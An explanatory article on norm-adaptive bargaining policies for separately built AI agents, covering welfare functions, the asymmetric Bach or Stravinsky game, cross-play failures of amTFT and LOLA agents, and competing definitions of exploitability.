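# Norm-adaptive bargaining policies and the trade-off between robustness and exploitability

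## Bargaining between separately built agents with different ideas of fairness

A norm-adaptive bargaining policy is a negotiating strategy that can follow more than one idea of a fair deal, depending on how the other side behaves. The term comes from *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), by Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, a paper about AI systems that different owners train separately and then send to deal with one another. A policy here is a complete plan that specifies what an agent does next for anything it may have observed so far.

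Economists call a situation a bargaining problem when several agreements would leave both sides better off than no agreement, but the sides rank those agreements differently. Firms negotiating a profitable trade, states negotiating a treaty to avoid war, and litigants negotiating a settlement faced such problems long before AI. A side's no-deal payoff is what it receives if the talks fail. An agreement is efficient (or Pareto-efficient) if no other available outcome would improve one side's position without worsening the other's. Breakdown, where the sides make incompatible demands and get only their no-deal payoffs, is inefficient because both could have had more.

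A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other player's strategy stays the same, so an agreement with this property is stable without an outside enforcer. Stastny and colleagues define a bargaining problem as a game with several efficient equilibria over which the players' preferences conflict.

### A game with more than one fair answer

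The smallest useful example is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, a textbook game about two people who want to attend a concert together but disagree about the composer. Each chooses B or S without seeing the other's choice. Stastny and colleagues use an asymmetric version with these payoffs, player 1's first:

| | Player 2 plays B | Player 2 plays S |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
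| **Player 1 plays S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria, because a player who deviates alone from either one gets zero. Both are also efficient, because moving from (4,1) to (2,2) helps player 2 but hurts player 1. In a third equilibrium, the players randomise independently, with player 1 choosing B two times in three and player 2 choosing it one time in three. They then match only four times in nine and average 4/3 and 2/3, which is worse for each of them than either agreement.

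One way to make a fairness norm exact is to choose the outcome that scores highest on a welfare function, a formula that scores an outcome for both sides together. Three welfare functions are especially common. The utilitarian function adds the payoffs. The egalitarian function uses only the smaller payoff. The Nash welfare function, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the two sides' gains over no deal. Here those gains equal the payoffs, because no deal is worth zero.

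If both players can see the same coin toss, they can also compromise by agreeing to play B on heads and S on tails. They then never mismatch, and they receive 3 and 1.5 on average.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play B | 4, 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Both play S | 2, 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Fair coin between them | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

A biased coin would not change this pattern. If the coin selects B with probability p, the average payoffs are 2 + 2p and 2 − p. Three reasonable formulas then give different answers, even though the game has only four cells. The sum of the payoffs, 4 + p, is highest when the players always choose B. The smaller payoff, 2 − p, is highest when they always choose S. The product, 4 + 2p − 2p², is highest when p is exactly one half.

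It is also not obvious which formula should be used. A defender of the product can argue that its choice does not depend on the units in which each side measures its payoffs. If all of player 2's numbers are doubled, as if switching to a smaller unit, the agreements become (4,2) and (2,4). The sum is now 6 however the coin is weighted, and the smaller payoff is highest under the fair coin, so both verdicts have changed even though only the units are different. The product is still highest under the fair coin. This seems a decisive advantage if there is no common scale for two people's satisfaction. But if the payoffs are in dollars, there is a common scale, and a defender of the sum can reply that tossing the coin loses fifty cents on average compared with always choosing B. A defender of the smaller payoff would set both points aside and ask why player 2 should accept 1 when 2 was available.

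Different ideas of fairness are a lasting feature of bargaining theory. Stastny and colleagues compare four well-known welfare functions on five properties that theorists have thought desirable, and none of them has all five. The properties include independence from the units used to measure payoffs and the requirement that enlarging the available payoffs should make nobody worse off.

### What symmetry would settle

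Ordinary Bach or Stravinsky is much easier. The two agreements give payoffs of (3,2) and (2,3), and a fair coin toss between them gives each player 2.5 on average. The game is symmetric, meaning that any pair of payoffs the players can get is also possible with the roles swapped. A welfare function is impartial if swapping the players' payoffs leaves the score unchanged, so every impartial function scores the two agreements equally. The coin gives the same total as either agreement, with a higher minimum and a higher product. Two strangers who had never discussed fairness could each work this out and expect the other to do the same, provided they had a coin that both could see.

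In the asymmetric game, swapped outcomes such as (1,4) do not exist, so the argument does not apply. Impartiality still rules out some outcomes. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a game whose two efficient equilibria pay (15,10) and (1,11). An impartial function must score (1,11) the same as (11,1), which is worse for both players than (15,10). A player who holds out for (1,11) therefore cannot justify it by an impartial principle. The same test rules out neither (4,1) nor (2,2), because neither is worse than the other for both players, even after swapping payoffs. Both are reasonable agreements, and people with different principles disagree about which to choose.

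Players could ignore fairness and choose the most conspicuous option, as people do when they arrange to meet "at the station" without saying where, but experiments with human subjects suggest that this is less reliable when each side prefers a different outcome. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that conspicuous labels on the options often helped people coordinate when the payoffs were equal. Once the payoffs differed even minutely, giving the players different favourites, the labels lost much of their effect and players often failed to coordinate.

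### Two companies and two norms

Suppose two companies each train a negotiating agent without consulting one another, and the agents meet in the asymmetric game. The first company thinks a good deal creates the most value, so its agent, as player 1, plays B. The second thinks a good deal protects whoever gets less, so its agent plays S. Each company could defend its choice, but both agents get nothing because their actions don't match.

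Each company's principle happens to favour its own side, but the agents would still end up with zero if the principles were exchanged, so disguised selfishness doesn't explain the failure. With player 1's builder as the egalitarian and player 2's as the utilitarian, player 1 would play S and player 2 would play B, each following a norm that favours the other side. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, meaning that the builders have trained their agents on inconsistent welfare functions.

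Designers start from different formulas. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) uses the product of gains as the benchmark for automated negotiators in areas such as supply contracts and the allocation of radio spectrum. Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich used the sum in an influential 2017 method for training cooperative agents.

Ordinary testing in self-play, where agents are paired with partners they trained with, can miss failures that appear in cross-play, where the partners trained separately. In the asymmetric game, two agents trained together to maximize the sum of their payoffs earn (4,1), and two trained together to maximize the smaller payoff earn (2,2). Both pairs coordinate successfully, but an agent from one pair matched with an agent from the other earns (0,0). Stastny and colleagues observed steep drops of this kind when they trained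 learning agents on different welfare functions.

Cross-play can fail even when the agents have no conflict of interest. *ConventionPlay* (2026) gives the example of two agents that both speak English, or both speak French, and can cooperate, while a mixed pair may be unable to. In games where the partners share a single score, a promising remedy is for the builders to agree in advance on a training method that discourages arbitrary habits. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested one such method, Other-Play, by building eleven competent versions of it that differed in the details of their code. Agents from different versions averaged 4.85 points together, against 4.89 for agents from separate training runs of the same version, a difference well within the margin of error. This remedy only partly carries over to bargaining, where the choice of a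 common method can also decide who gets the larger share, and the builders may disagree about that just as their agents would.

Separately built agents have already begun to bargain with each other. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that companies' agents were negotiating supplier contracts. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Every agent came from the same developer, so the trial offers little evidence about bargaining between separately built agents. By October 2026 Anthropic was working on "negotiation norms" for dealings between models, according to a *Financial Times* report that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed in *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026). Such norms would help most if other developers adopted compatible ones.

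### Disagreement, defection and secrecy

Much of the research on cooperation between learning agents concerns a different failure, usually modeled by the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Both know what cooperation would consist of, but each is tempted to take advantage of a partner who cooperates. The usual remedy is to make defection unprofitable by punishing it in later rounds.

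The asymmetric game contains no such temptation. Against a partner who plays B, playing S earns zero instead of 1 or 4. An agent that fails to match gains nothing at its partner's expense, and a partner that punishes it only prolongs the run of zeros. Stastny and colleagues therefore argue that agents should treat the two cases differently. The distinction is less clear over many rounds, because player 2 might keep playing S in the hope that player 1 will switch to S, which would earn player 2 an extra point in every later round. An agent that insists on S because it considers S fair can make exactly the same moves as one that insists on it to earn more.

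A second familiar explanation for failed bargains is private information. Clifton's essay *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* discusses why highly capable AI systems might still fight at a cost to all of them. It describes a country that attacks because it thinks its rival will probably give up without much of a fight. If each side learned how willing the other was to fight, a peaceful settlement would become possible. Clifton distinguishes this problem from the inability to make binding promises, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and from miscoordination. The central case of miscoordination is incompatible commitments, where each side binds itself to accept only certain settlements before it knows what the other has committed to.

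The clash of B and S is a case of miscoordination, since both players know every number in the table and still fail. Clifton argues that better disclosure does not remove the danger, because agents will sometimes have to commit while uncertain about the other side's commitments. Even if both companies published their norms a month ahead, they would learn only that they disagreed, not which of them should give way.

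Real negotiations will usually mix these causes, since parties seldom know each other's payoffs and often have reason to misstate their own. Some breakdowns don't involve ideas of fairness. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a creator's agent that receives a dozen licence requests at once, infers that demand is high and raises its price, and the buyers' agents then refuse. A more flexible sense of fairness would do little to help an agent with a faulty pricing rule, but it could help the two companies above a good deal.

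Suppose player 2's agent will play S regardless. Player 1's agent gets 2 by accepting S and nothing by insisting on B, so it does better by accepting. But if player 2's builder can count on that, the builder gets 2 from an agent that insists on S and only 1 from an agent that accepts B. Player 1 then gets half of what it would have received under B. An agent's exploitability is its exposure to counterparts that demand more because they expect it to yield. An agent that never yields avoids this, but gets nothing whenever it meets another unyielding agent with a different norm. The designer therefore has to decide how far an agent should yield to the other side's idea of fairness.

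## Policies that can follow more than one fairness norm

An agent that follows a fairness norm needs a welfare function to pick out the best outcome. It must also be able to recognise when the other side is aiming at a different outcome, and know how to respond. Stastny and colleagues therefore include both abilities in their definition of a norm.

### Norms, and rules for moving between them

In a two-player game, a norm in their sense gives each player a set of policies that comply with it, a set of policies for punishing deviation, and a test that takes everything the player has observed so far and returns a verdict on whether the counterpart has deviated. A player follows the norm by playing a compliant policy until the test detects a deviation, and a punishing policy once it does.

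Suppose the asymmetric game repeats for many rounds. Under a norm based on the sum of the payoffs, both players comply by playing B every round, and player 1 detects a deviation when player 2 plays S. Two builders who agree that (4,1) is fair can still give their agents different norms, because one agent may start punishing after one S and the other only after five.

Punishment is hard to recognise in this game because each player punishes with the same action that its favourite agreement requires. If player 2 can see and respond to player 1's action, player 1's harshest fixed action is B, which leaves player 2 with at most 1, whereas S would allow it 2. Player 2's harshest fixed action is S, which holds player 1 to 2 instead of 4. After player 1 plays B many times in a row, player 2 cannot tell from the actions alone whether player 1 is punishing it or maximising the sum of their payoffs.

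A norm-adaptive policy chooses between two or more norms based on the history of play, then acts as the chosen norm requires. The rule for choosing can be very simple, such as "maximize the sum of payoffs until the counterpart has played S three times, then maximize the smaller payoff". An inflexible norm-following policy uses the same norm after every history.

If both players share a rule for moving between norms, that rule can work as a higher-order norm. Suppose two builders agree to settle any clash with a coin flip that both agents can see, where heads means B. An agent that insists on S after heads has deviated, and its counterpart may punish it, even though S is a reasonable choice under an ordinary norm. But the builders can disagree at this level too. In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft that preceded the paper, Stastny, Treutlein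 and colleagues note that agents willing to randomise will still prefer different odds. In the asymmetric game, player 1 wants a coin that favours B and player 2 wants one that favours S, so choosing the coin is a new bargaining problem.

### How norm-adaptive policies differ from merely accommodating ones

Two other kinds of policy also adjust to the counterpart. A best-responding policy predicts what the counterpart will do and chooses the action with the highest payoff against it. An always-yielding policy accepts any terms the counterpart insists on. If player 2 plays S in every round of the asymmetric game, both policies end up playing S and earning 2 a round, as does a norm-adaptive policy, provided one of its norms recommends S.

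In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a norm-adaptive policy whose norms all call for mutual cooperation behaves differently from both a best-responding policy and an always-yielding one. If the partner always cooperates, the best-responding policy defects in every round, while the norm-adaptive policy keeps cooperating. If the partner defects, the norm-adaptive policy punishes it, while the always-yielding policy keeps cooperating and gets the lowest payoff.

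The policies also differ in how they treat unreasonable demands. In the game whose two efficient equilibria pay (15,10) and (1,11), no impartial welfare function supports the second. If player 2 insists on it, a best-responding player 1 settles for 1 because it cannot do better by deviating alone, and so does a player 1 that always yields. A player 1 that adapts only among impartial norms refuses. Refusing lowers payoffs while the standoff lasts, but player 2 gains nothing from its demand.

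What a norm-adaptive policy will accept therefore depends on the norms its builder includes. If the builder adds a norm that favours (1,11), the policy will accept that too, and with enough such norms it becomes an always-yielding policy.

### From tit-for-tat to switching norms

Stastny and colleagues built their norm-adaptive agent from approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), Lerer and Peysakhovich's 2017 method. Ordinary tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. That works in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where one of the two moves is cooperation, but in more complex games no single move counts as cooperation.

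An amTFT agent learns two policies through reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward). One policy cooperates by maximising the sum of both players' payoffs, and the other punishes. During play, the agent compares what the counterpart earned with what the counterpart would have earned by cooperating, and keeps a running total of the excess, called the debit. When the debit grows too large, the agent punishes for long enough to cancel the gain, then returns to cooperation.

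In the version called amTFT(w), the cooperative policy maximises any welfare function w that the builder chooses. Stastny and colleagues also made the punishment harsher by training the punishing policy to minimise the counterpart's reward. They simplified the debit because estimates from simulating many rounds ahead were so noisy that agents detected defections that had not happened.

amTFT(w) fails in two ways under normative disagreement. In the asymmetric game, the agent doesn't react to the disagreement. If player 1 expects B and player 2 plays S, player 2 earns 0 instead of 1, and because it gains nothing, its debit does not grow. Player 1 keeps playing B, and the agents clash in every round until the game ends. In a more complicated grid game, Stastny and colleagues found that the agent misclassified some of its counterpart's actions as defection, and punished them, when the counterpart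 was pursuing another impartial welfare function.

The norm-adaptive version, amTFT(W), takes a set W of welfare functions in place of a single one. It works as follows:

1. The agent picks a function from W, at random or in order of preference, and plays the cooperative policy for that function.
2. If the counterpart's behaviour fits the same function, the agent continues.
3. If the behaviour fits a different function in W, the agent treats the clash as a disagreement about norms and draws a function from W again.
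4. If no function in W explains the behaviour and the agent detects defection, it punishes just as amTFT(w) would.

The agent checks whether it and its counterpart are following different fairness norms before it checks for defection, so it does not punish the counterpart for following another norm in the agent's own set.

A short trace shows the method at work. Let player 1's set contain two functions: the sum, which recommends B, and an inequity-averse function, which penalises unequal payoffs and recommends S. Player 2's set contains only the inequity-averse function. Assume that player 1 starts with the sum, runs its checks after every round and draws each function with equal probability. One possible course of play is this:

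| Round | Player 1 follows | Actions | Payoffs | Player 1's next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum | B, S | 0, 0 | S fits the other function, so it draws again |
| 2 | Sum, by chance | B, S | 0, 0 | Draws again |
| 3 | Inequity-averse | S, S | 2, 2 | Continues |
| 4 onwards | Inequity-averse | S, S | 2, 2 | Continues |

Each new draw has an even chance of ending the clash, so the clash lasts two rounds on average. Over twenty rounds, player 1 can expect a total payoff of about 36, compared with 40 for perfect agreement and 0 for an agent that keeps playing B.

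When both agents have both functions, both draw again after a clash. They match half the time, so the clash again lasts two rounds on average. They are equally likely to settle on B or S. Over many such games, ignoring the few lost rounds, the players average 3 and 1.5, the same as if they had shared a fair coin.

The randomness is essential. If each agent always adopted the other's norm after a clash, player 1 would switch to S just as player 2 switched to B. They would clash again, swap back, and never settle on the same norm.

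An agent need not draw every function in W with equal probability. Stastny and colleagues suggest that when W is large, an agent should favour the functions its counterpart is most likely to hold. They add that it may also want to favour the functions it likes best. When both agents favour the functions they like best, agreement takes longer. If each agent in the asymmetric game draws its own favourite 90% of the time, a new pair of draws matches only 18% of the time, and a clash lasts between five and six rounds on average.

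The small game leaves step 4 largely untested because Player 2 can only play B or S, and each fits one of the two functions. An agent with both functions can therefore explain any single action. Distinguishing disagreement from defection requires a game with more possible behaviors.

### Training and scoring agents with a single norm

Stastny and colleagues used four games: the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the repeated asymmetric game, the Coin Game and the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gains 1 by taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The players do best overall by leaving each other's coins alone, but each is tempted to take them. The asymmetric bargaining Coin Game combines a similar temptation with a choice between unequal ways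 of cooperating.

In each game they trained agents both with amTFT(w) and with an older method, LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). An ordinary learning agent repeatedly adjusts its policy in the direction that would most increase its own payoff if the other agent's policy were fixed. A LOLA agent takes into account that the other agent is learning too. It assumes that the other agent is about to make one ordinary adjustment, and it improves its own policy against the other agent's policy as it will be after that adjustment, as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains.

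The size and direction of agent 2's adjustment depend on what agent 1 is doing, so agent 1 can influence them. In symbols, let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ the payoffs these policies produce. Where an ordinary learner follows the slope of V₁ with respect to θ₁, a LOLA agent adds a further term:

change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here δ and η are step sizes, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 would benefit from changes in agent 2's policy. The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how much a change in agent 1's policy would alter agent 2's next update. Together they push agent 1 towards behaviour that leads agent 2 to learn what benefits agent 1.

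In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LOLA agents mostly learn tit-for-tat, while two ordinary learners end up defecting. *COLA* (2022) describes a known flaw in LOLA, which is that each agent assumes its partner is an ordinary learner, even when the partner also uses LOLA. For bargaining, it matters more that LOLA agents shape each other's learning only during training. After that, the policy is fixed and can respond to a stranger only in ways it has already learned.

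LOLA also has no setting for a fairness norm, so Stastny and colleagues sorted the trained pairs afterwards by the welfare function their payoffs came closest to maximising. With amTFT(w), they set the function directly. They used either the sum of the players' payoffs or an inequity-averse function, which subtracts β times the average gap between the players' earnings from that sum. The experiments measured the gap on smoothed running totals. On plain payoffs per round, (4,1) scores 5 − 3β and (2,2) scores 4, so (2,2) scores higher once β exceeds one third. Stastny and colleagues explain in the draft that they chose these two functions mainly because standard reinforcement learning can maximise them easily, not because either has a special moral appeal.

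The score for success also needed care, because any single welfare function would have favoured the agents trained on it. Their solution was to score every outcome under each welfare function in the experiment and keep the highest result. Under each function, breakdown counts as 0 and the best achievable outcome as 1:

score = the largest value, over all w in the set, of (w(outcome) − w(breakdown)) / (w(best) − w(breakdown))

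If the two functions in the asymmetric game are the sum of the payoffs and the smaller payoff, (4,1) scores 1 because it has the highest possible sum, and (2,2) scores 1 because it has the highest possible minimum. A fair coin flip between them scores 0.9, since its expected sum of 4.5 is nine tenths of 5. The score treats both norms equally, but it doesn't measure who got the larger share. Player 1 can lose half its payoff by accepting S and the pair still scores 1, so the score measures robustness but not exploitability.

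### The drop in cross-play

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the two bargaining games, separately trained agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different welfare functions did much worse.

The draft gives the payoffs in the asymmetric game, averaged over 40 training runs in self-play and, for LOLA in cross-play, over 40 random pairs from different runs:

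| Agents | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| amTFT, sum, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| amTFT, sum, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| amTFT, inequity-averse, trained together | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| amTFT, inequity-averse, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| amTFT, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, trained separately | 1.30 | 0.70 |

When one amTFT agent used the sum as its welfare function and the other used the inequity-averse function, they earned zero regardless of which player used which. This is unsurprising because neither agent can switch to a different welfare function.

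The LOLA result is more worrying for builders who hope to avoid the problem by agreeing on a training method. These agents were all trained with the same method on the same game, and nobody had given them different ideas of fairness. Chance differences between training runs still led some pairs to always play B, some to always play S, and some to alternate. When agents from different runs were paired, they earned about half as much as agents from the same run. Their averages of 1.30 and 0.70 are very close to the 4/3 and 2/3 they would get in the equilibrium where each player randomises independently.

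Some choices in the 2021 paper make the contrast between norms look cleaner than it was. In the asymmetric game, agents trained on the sum sometimes learned to play S together, and Stastny and colleagues discarded those runs. That was reasonable if they aimed to study a clash between two known norms. But a real builder could train such agents without noticing the problem, because the agents would coordinate perfectly in self-play on a norm the builder did not choose.

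In the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, LOLA produced mostly egalitarian agents. For comparison, the researchers labelled the agents slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome as utilitarian, and found little extra failure when the two groups played each other. The evidence that different norms cause serious problems in that game therefore comes mostly from amTFT.

### What a second norm adds

Stastny and colleagues gave each agent in the asymmetric game a set of norms and let it redraw from that set with equal probabilities. The agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no norm in common, and every other pairing came close to an efficient outcome.

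The draft has a simpler version in which the agents talk before they play. Each announces the set of welfare functions it is willing to follow. If the sets overlap, the agents draw one function at random from the overlap and both play by it. If not, player 1 falls back on the sum and player 2 on the inequity-averse function. The average payoffs were as follows, player 1's first:

| | Player 2 announces sum | Player 2 announces inequity-averse | Player 2 announces both |
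|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 announces sum** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 announces inequity-averse** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 announces both** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

An agent that announces both functions never ends up with zero. Stastny and colleagues compare this with a game in which both players get 1 for matching on either of two options. An agent in that game loses nothing by announcing that it will accept both options, because it prefers neither. In the asymmetric game, flexibility can lower an agent's payoff. If player 2 has announced both functions, player 1 gets 3 by also announcing both but 4 by announcing only the sum.

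The 2021 paper argues that an agent never makes things worse by adding functions to its set. If an agent switches from amTFT(w) to amTFT(W), where W contains w, neither side should lose and one or both may gain. This is easiest to see when the agent begins with w. Nothing changes if its counterpart also follows w, but if the counterpart follows another function in W, the two can reach an agreement instead of clashing permanently.

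The results from the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game fit this claim less neatly. These are the normalised scores, reading the rows as player 1 and the columns as player 2:

| | Sum | Inequity-averse | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The score is lowest by far, at 0.12, when player 1 uses the sum and player 2 uses the inequity-averse function. It rises to 0.69 if player 2 accepts both functions, and to 0.91 if player 1 does instead.

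With the norms swapped, however, two inflexible agents already score 0.92. A clash of norms in this game is therefore disastrous or almost harmless depending on which player holds which norm, whereas in the simple asymmetric game the agents got zero both ways. The way amTFT detects defection may explain part of this. The agent adds to the debit when its counterpart earns more than it would have earned by cooperating. If the sum favours player 1 here, as it does in the simple game, then each agent in the bad pairing pursues the norm that favours itself, and each treats the other's gains as defection and punishes them. In the reverse pairing, each pursues the norm that favours the other, so neither finds anything to punish. This doesn't explain how the second pair coordinates so well, since two over-generous agents in the simple game would play S and B and get nothing.

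Cross-play tests of bargaining agents need to try each norm in each role, because a builder who tests only one arrangement could reach the wrong conclusion about whether two norms are compatible.

Flexibility did not always help in the grid game. When player 1 had only the sum, player 2 scored better with the sum alone (0.82) than with both functions (0.69). An inflexible, inequity-averse player 1 scored at least as well as a flexible one against every counterpart, by margins of 0.04 to 0.07, but without standard errors it is hard to know whether differences that small are real. The drop from 0.82 to 0.69 is larger, perhaps because an agent with two functions has more chances to misread its partner and switch when it shouldn't.

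These scores do not measure the downside of flexibility. Stastny and colleagues address that separately, with a mathematical bound on how robust an unexploitable policy can be.

### A fixed list of norms

The builder of an amTFT(W) agent has to list every welfare function in advance. The agent can cope with an unlisted function if that function selects the same behaviour as a listed one. In the asymmetric game, for instance, the smaller-payoff and inequity-averse functions both select S. But an unlisted function that selects different behaviour from all the listed ones can badly confuse the agent.

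Suppose player 2 follows the Nash welfare function by alternating between B and S, which would give the players 3 and 1.5 on average if player 1 alternated in step. Player 1 knows only the sum and the inequity-averse function, and checks after every round as in the trace above. After a match, player 1 repeats its action while player 2 switches, so they clash in the next round. Player 1 then draws again and has an even chance of matching. In the long run they match in only one round out of three, and player 1 averages 1. An inflexible agent that always played B would match in every second round and average 2. Player 1 does worse by being flexible because it treats player 2's stable compromise as repeated changes of mind.

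The builder could write a better switching rule that looks for patterns over several rounds, and could add the Nash function to the list, but both repairs depend on the builder foreseeing the problem. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for agents that learn when to switch instead of following a hard-coded procedure. They also suggest training agents to discuss the principles behind their choices, such as whether the units of payoff should matter, in the hope that the agents could resolve disagreements that neither builder foresaw.

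A second assumption is that both agents know the game and each other's payoffs. Without that knowledge, an agent cannot work out which welfare function its counterpart is maximising. Suppose player 1 wrongly believes that player 2 gets only 0.5 when both play S. Player 1 would think that (4,1) was better for both players than S, and would find no impartial norm that explained why player 2 kept choosing S. It would therefore have no reason to redraw, and a disagreement it could have resolved would continue.

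Agents could try to agree on the facts before bargaining over the outcome. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Collaborative game specification* studies a procedure by which agents with different private models of their situation try to agree on a common one. In its simple version, agents must sometimes refuse to take part, because otherwise their counterparts would have too little incentive to tell the truth. Some attempts therefore fail even when everyone plays the best available strategy. Even two fully honest agents who both want to maximise the sum can make incompatible demands, because they have different beliefs about what each agreement will produce.

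### Learning to adapt from varied partners

Later research has shown that agents can learn to adapt without a hand-written switching rule, though in a game without bargaining. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents played half of their games against another learning agent and half against a randomly drawn strategy. Each such strategy was defined by five probabilities, one for cooperating in the first round and one for cooperating after each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to infer it from the moves.

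Agents trained in this mixture learned to cooperate with each other, but this depended on their having to work out the partner's strategy. When the researchers removed the simple strategies from the mixture, or told the agents at the start whom they were facing, the agents learned to defect.

Weis and colleagues then studied the steps of the process separately. An agent trained only against the simple strategies learned to identify its opponent and move towards the best response within a single game. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by making cooperation on unfair terms its best response. When two extortionate agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and they ended up cooperating more. Weis and colleagues expect the approach to scale to foundation models, which already adapt to what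 they observe within a single interaction.

The adaptive agent in this experiment is a best-responder in the sense used above. It learned which actions earned it the most reward against each partner, and nothing in its training gave it a reason to refuse terms that no fairness norm would support. The encouraging final step, in which two extortionate agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma can both back down towards the same cooperative outcome, may not carry over to bargaining. In the asymmetric game, one agent would push for B and the other for S, so they would have no single outcome to converge on.

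*Convex Markov Games* (2024) builds fairness directly into agents' objectives. In ordinary Bach or Stravinsky, with symmetric payoffs of (3,2) and (2,3), it penalises both players for any difference between how often they attend Bach together and how often they attend Stravinsky together. In all ten trials, the players settled on choosing their own favourite 60% of the time, regardless of what had happened the day before.

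The result is almost perfectly fair but very wasteful. Two players who choose independently in this way match only 48% of the time, so each gets an average payoff of 1.2, compared with the 2.5 they could each have averaged by taking turns. Even when both players share a fairness norm that leaves no dispute over who should get more, they still have to coordinate on how to carry it out.

In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues study how to correct such built-in social incentives when players have unequal positions in a social dilemma, where individual incentives conflict with collective welfare. The correction could make agents fairer by their own builder's standard, but an agent would still need a way to respond to a counterpart whose builder had chosen a different standard.

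## What it means for a bargaining policy to be exploitable

A norm-adaptive policy reaches more agreements partly because it sometimes accepts terms that favour the other side. Whether this makes it exploitable depends on the definition, and researchers use three. In the equilibrium sense, a policy is exploitable if its counterpart can gain by switching to a harder policy. In the fair-point sense, it is exploitable if it accepts less than its fair result while the other side gets more than its own fair result. In the incentive sense, the one used so far, it is exploitable if others demand more because they know it will yield. These senses often coincide, but in the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game a policy can be exploitable in one sense and not in another.

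### Gains from a harder policy

Game theorists usually measure exploitability by what a player could gain by deviating. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, define it as the largest gain available to any one player who changes strategy while everyone else stays put. For a pair of policies π, where Vᵢ is player i's payoff and π₋ᵢ is the other player's policy:

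exploitability(π) = the largest value, over both players i and all alternative policies π′ᵢ, of Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π)

Suppose both players announce the sum and the inequity-averse norm in the version of the asymmetric game where agents announce their norms first. Player 1 could gain 1 by announcing only the sum, and player 2 could gain 0.5 by announcing only the inequity-averse norm, so the exploitability of the pair is 1. Stastny and colleagues use the equilibrium sense of exploitability to derive their limit on how robust an unexploitable policy can be.

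The measure counts gains from giving way as well as gains from demanding more. If player 1 plays B and player 2 plays S, both get zero, and player 1 could gain 2 by giving way and switching to S. This clash therefore has an exploitability of 2, higher than that of the two flexible agents, although neither player is taking advantage of the other. For bargaining, it makes more sense to count only the gains from demanding more.

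Liu and colleagues also study the highest total payoff that players can reach at each permitted level of exploitability. The asymmetric game has no trade-off between the two, because always playing B gives the highest total and is an equilibrium. But the calculation is over joint plans for both players, and a builder chooses only one player's policy and has to guess the other's.

### Less than a fair share

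Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* starts from a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, mutual cooperation gives both agents 3 points, mutual defection gives both 2, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. If both cooperate throughout, the result is (12,12), and if both defect throughout, it is (8,8). Suppose the other agent will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one if you cooperate in all four. The result would be (9,14), which is efficient and gives you one point more than mutual defection throughout.

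Yudkowsky argues that a rational agent should refuse (9,14), because if others can predict that it would accept, they will offer it nothing better. He therefore calls an agent exploitable, relative to a fair outcome, if it accepts any result that is worse for it and better for its opponent than that outcome.

This definition needs a fair outcome to start from, and Yudkowsky assumes one, calling it "magical". In the asymmetric game, whether player 1 is exploitable when it accepts (2,2) depends on which outcome is taken as fair. It is exploitable relative to (4,1), because it gets 2 less and player 2 gets 1 more, and also relative to the fair coin's (3,1.5). If (2,2) is itself the fair outcome, player 1 has only accepted a fair deal.

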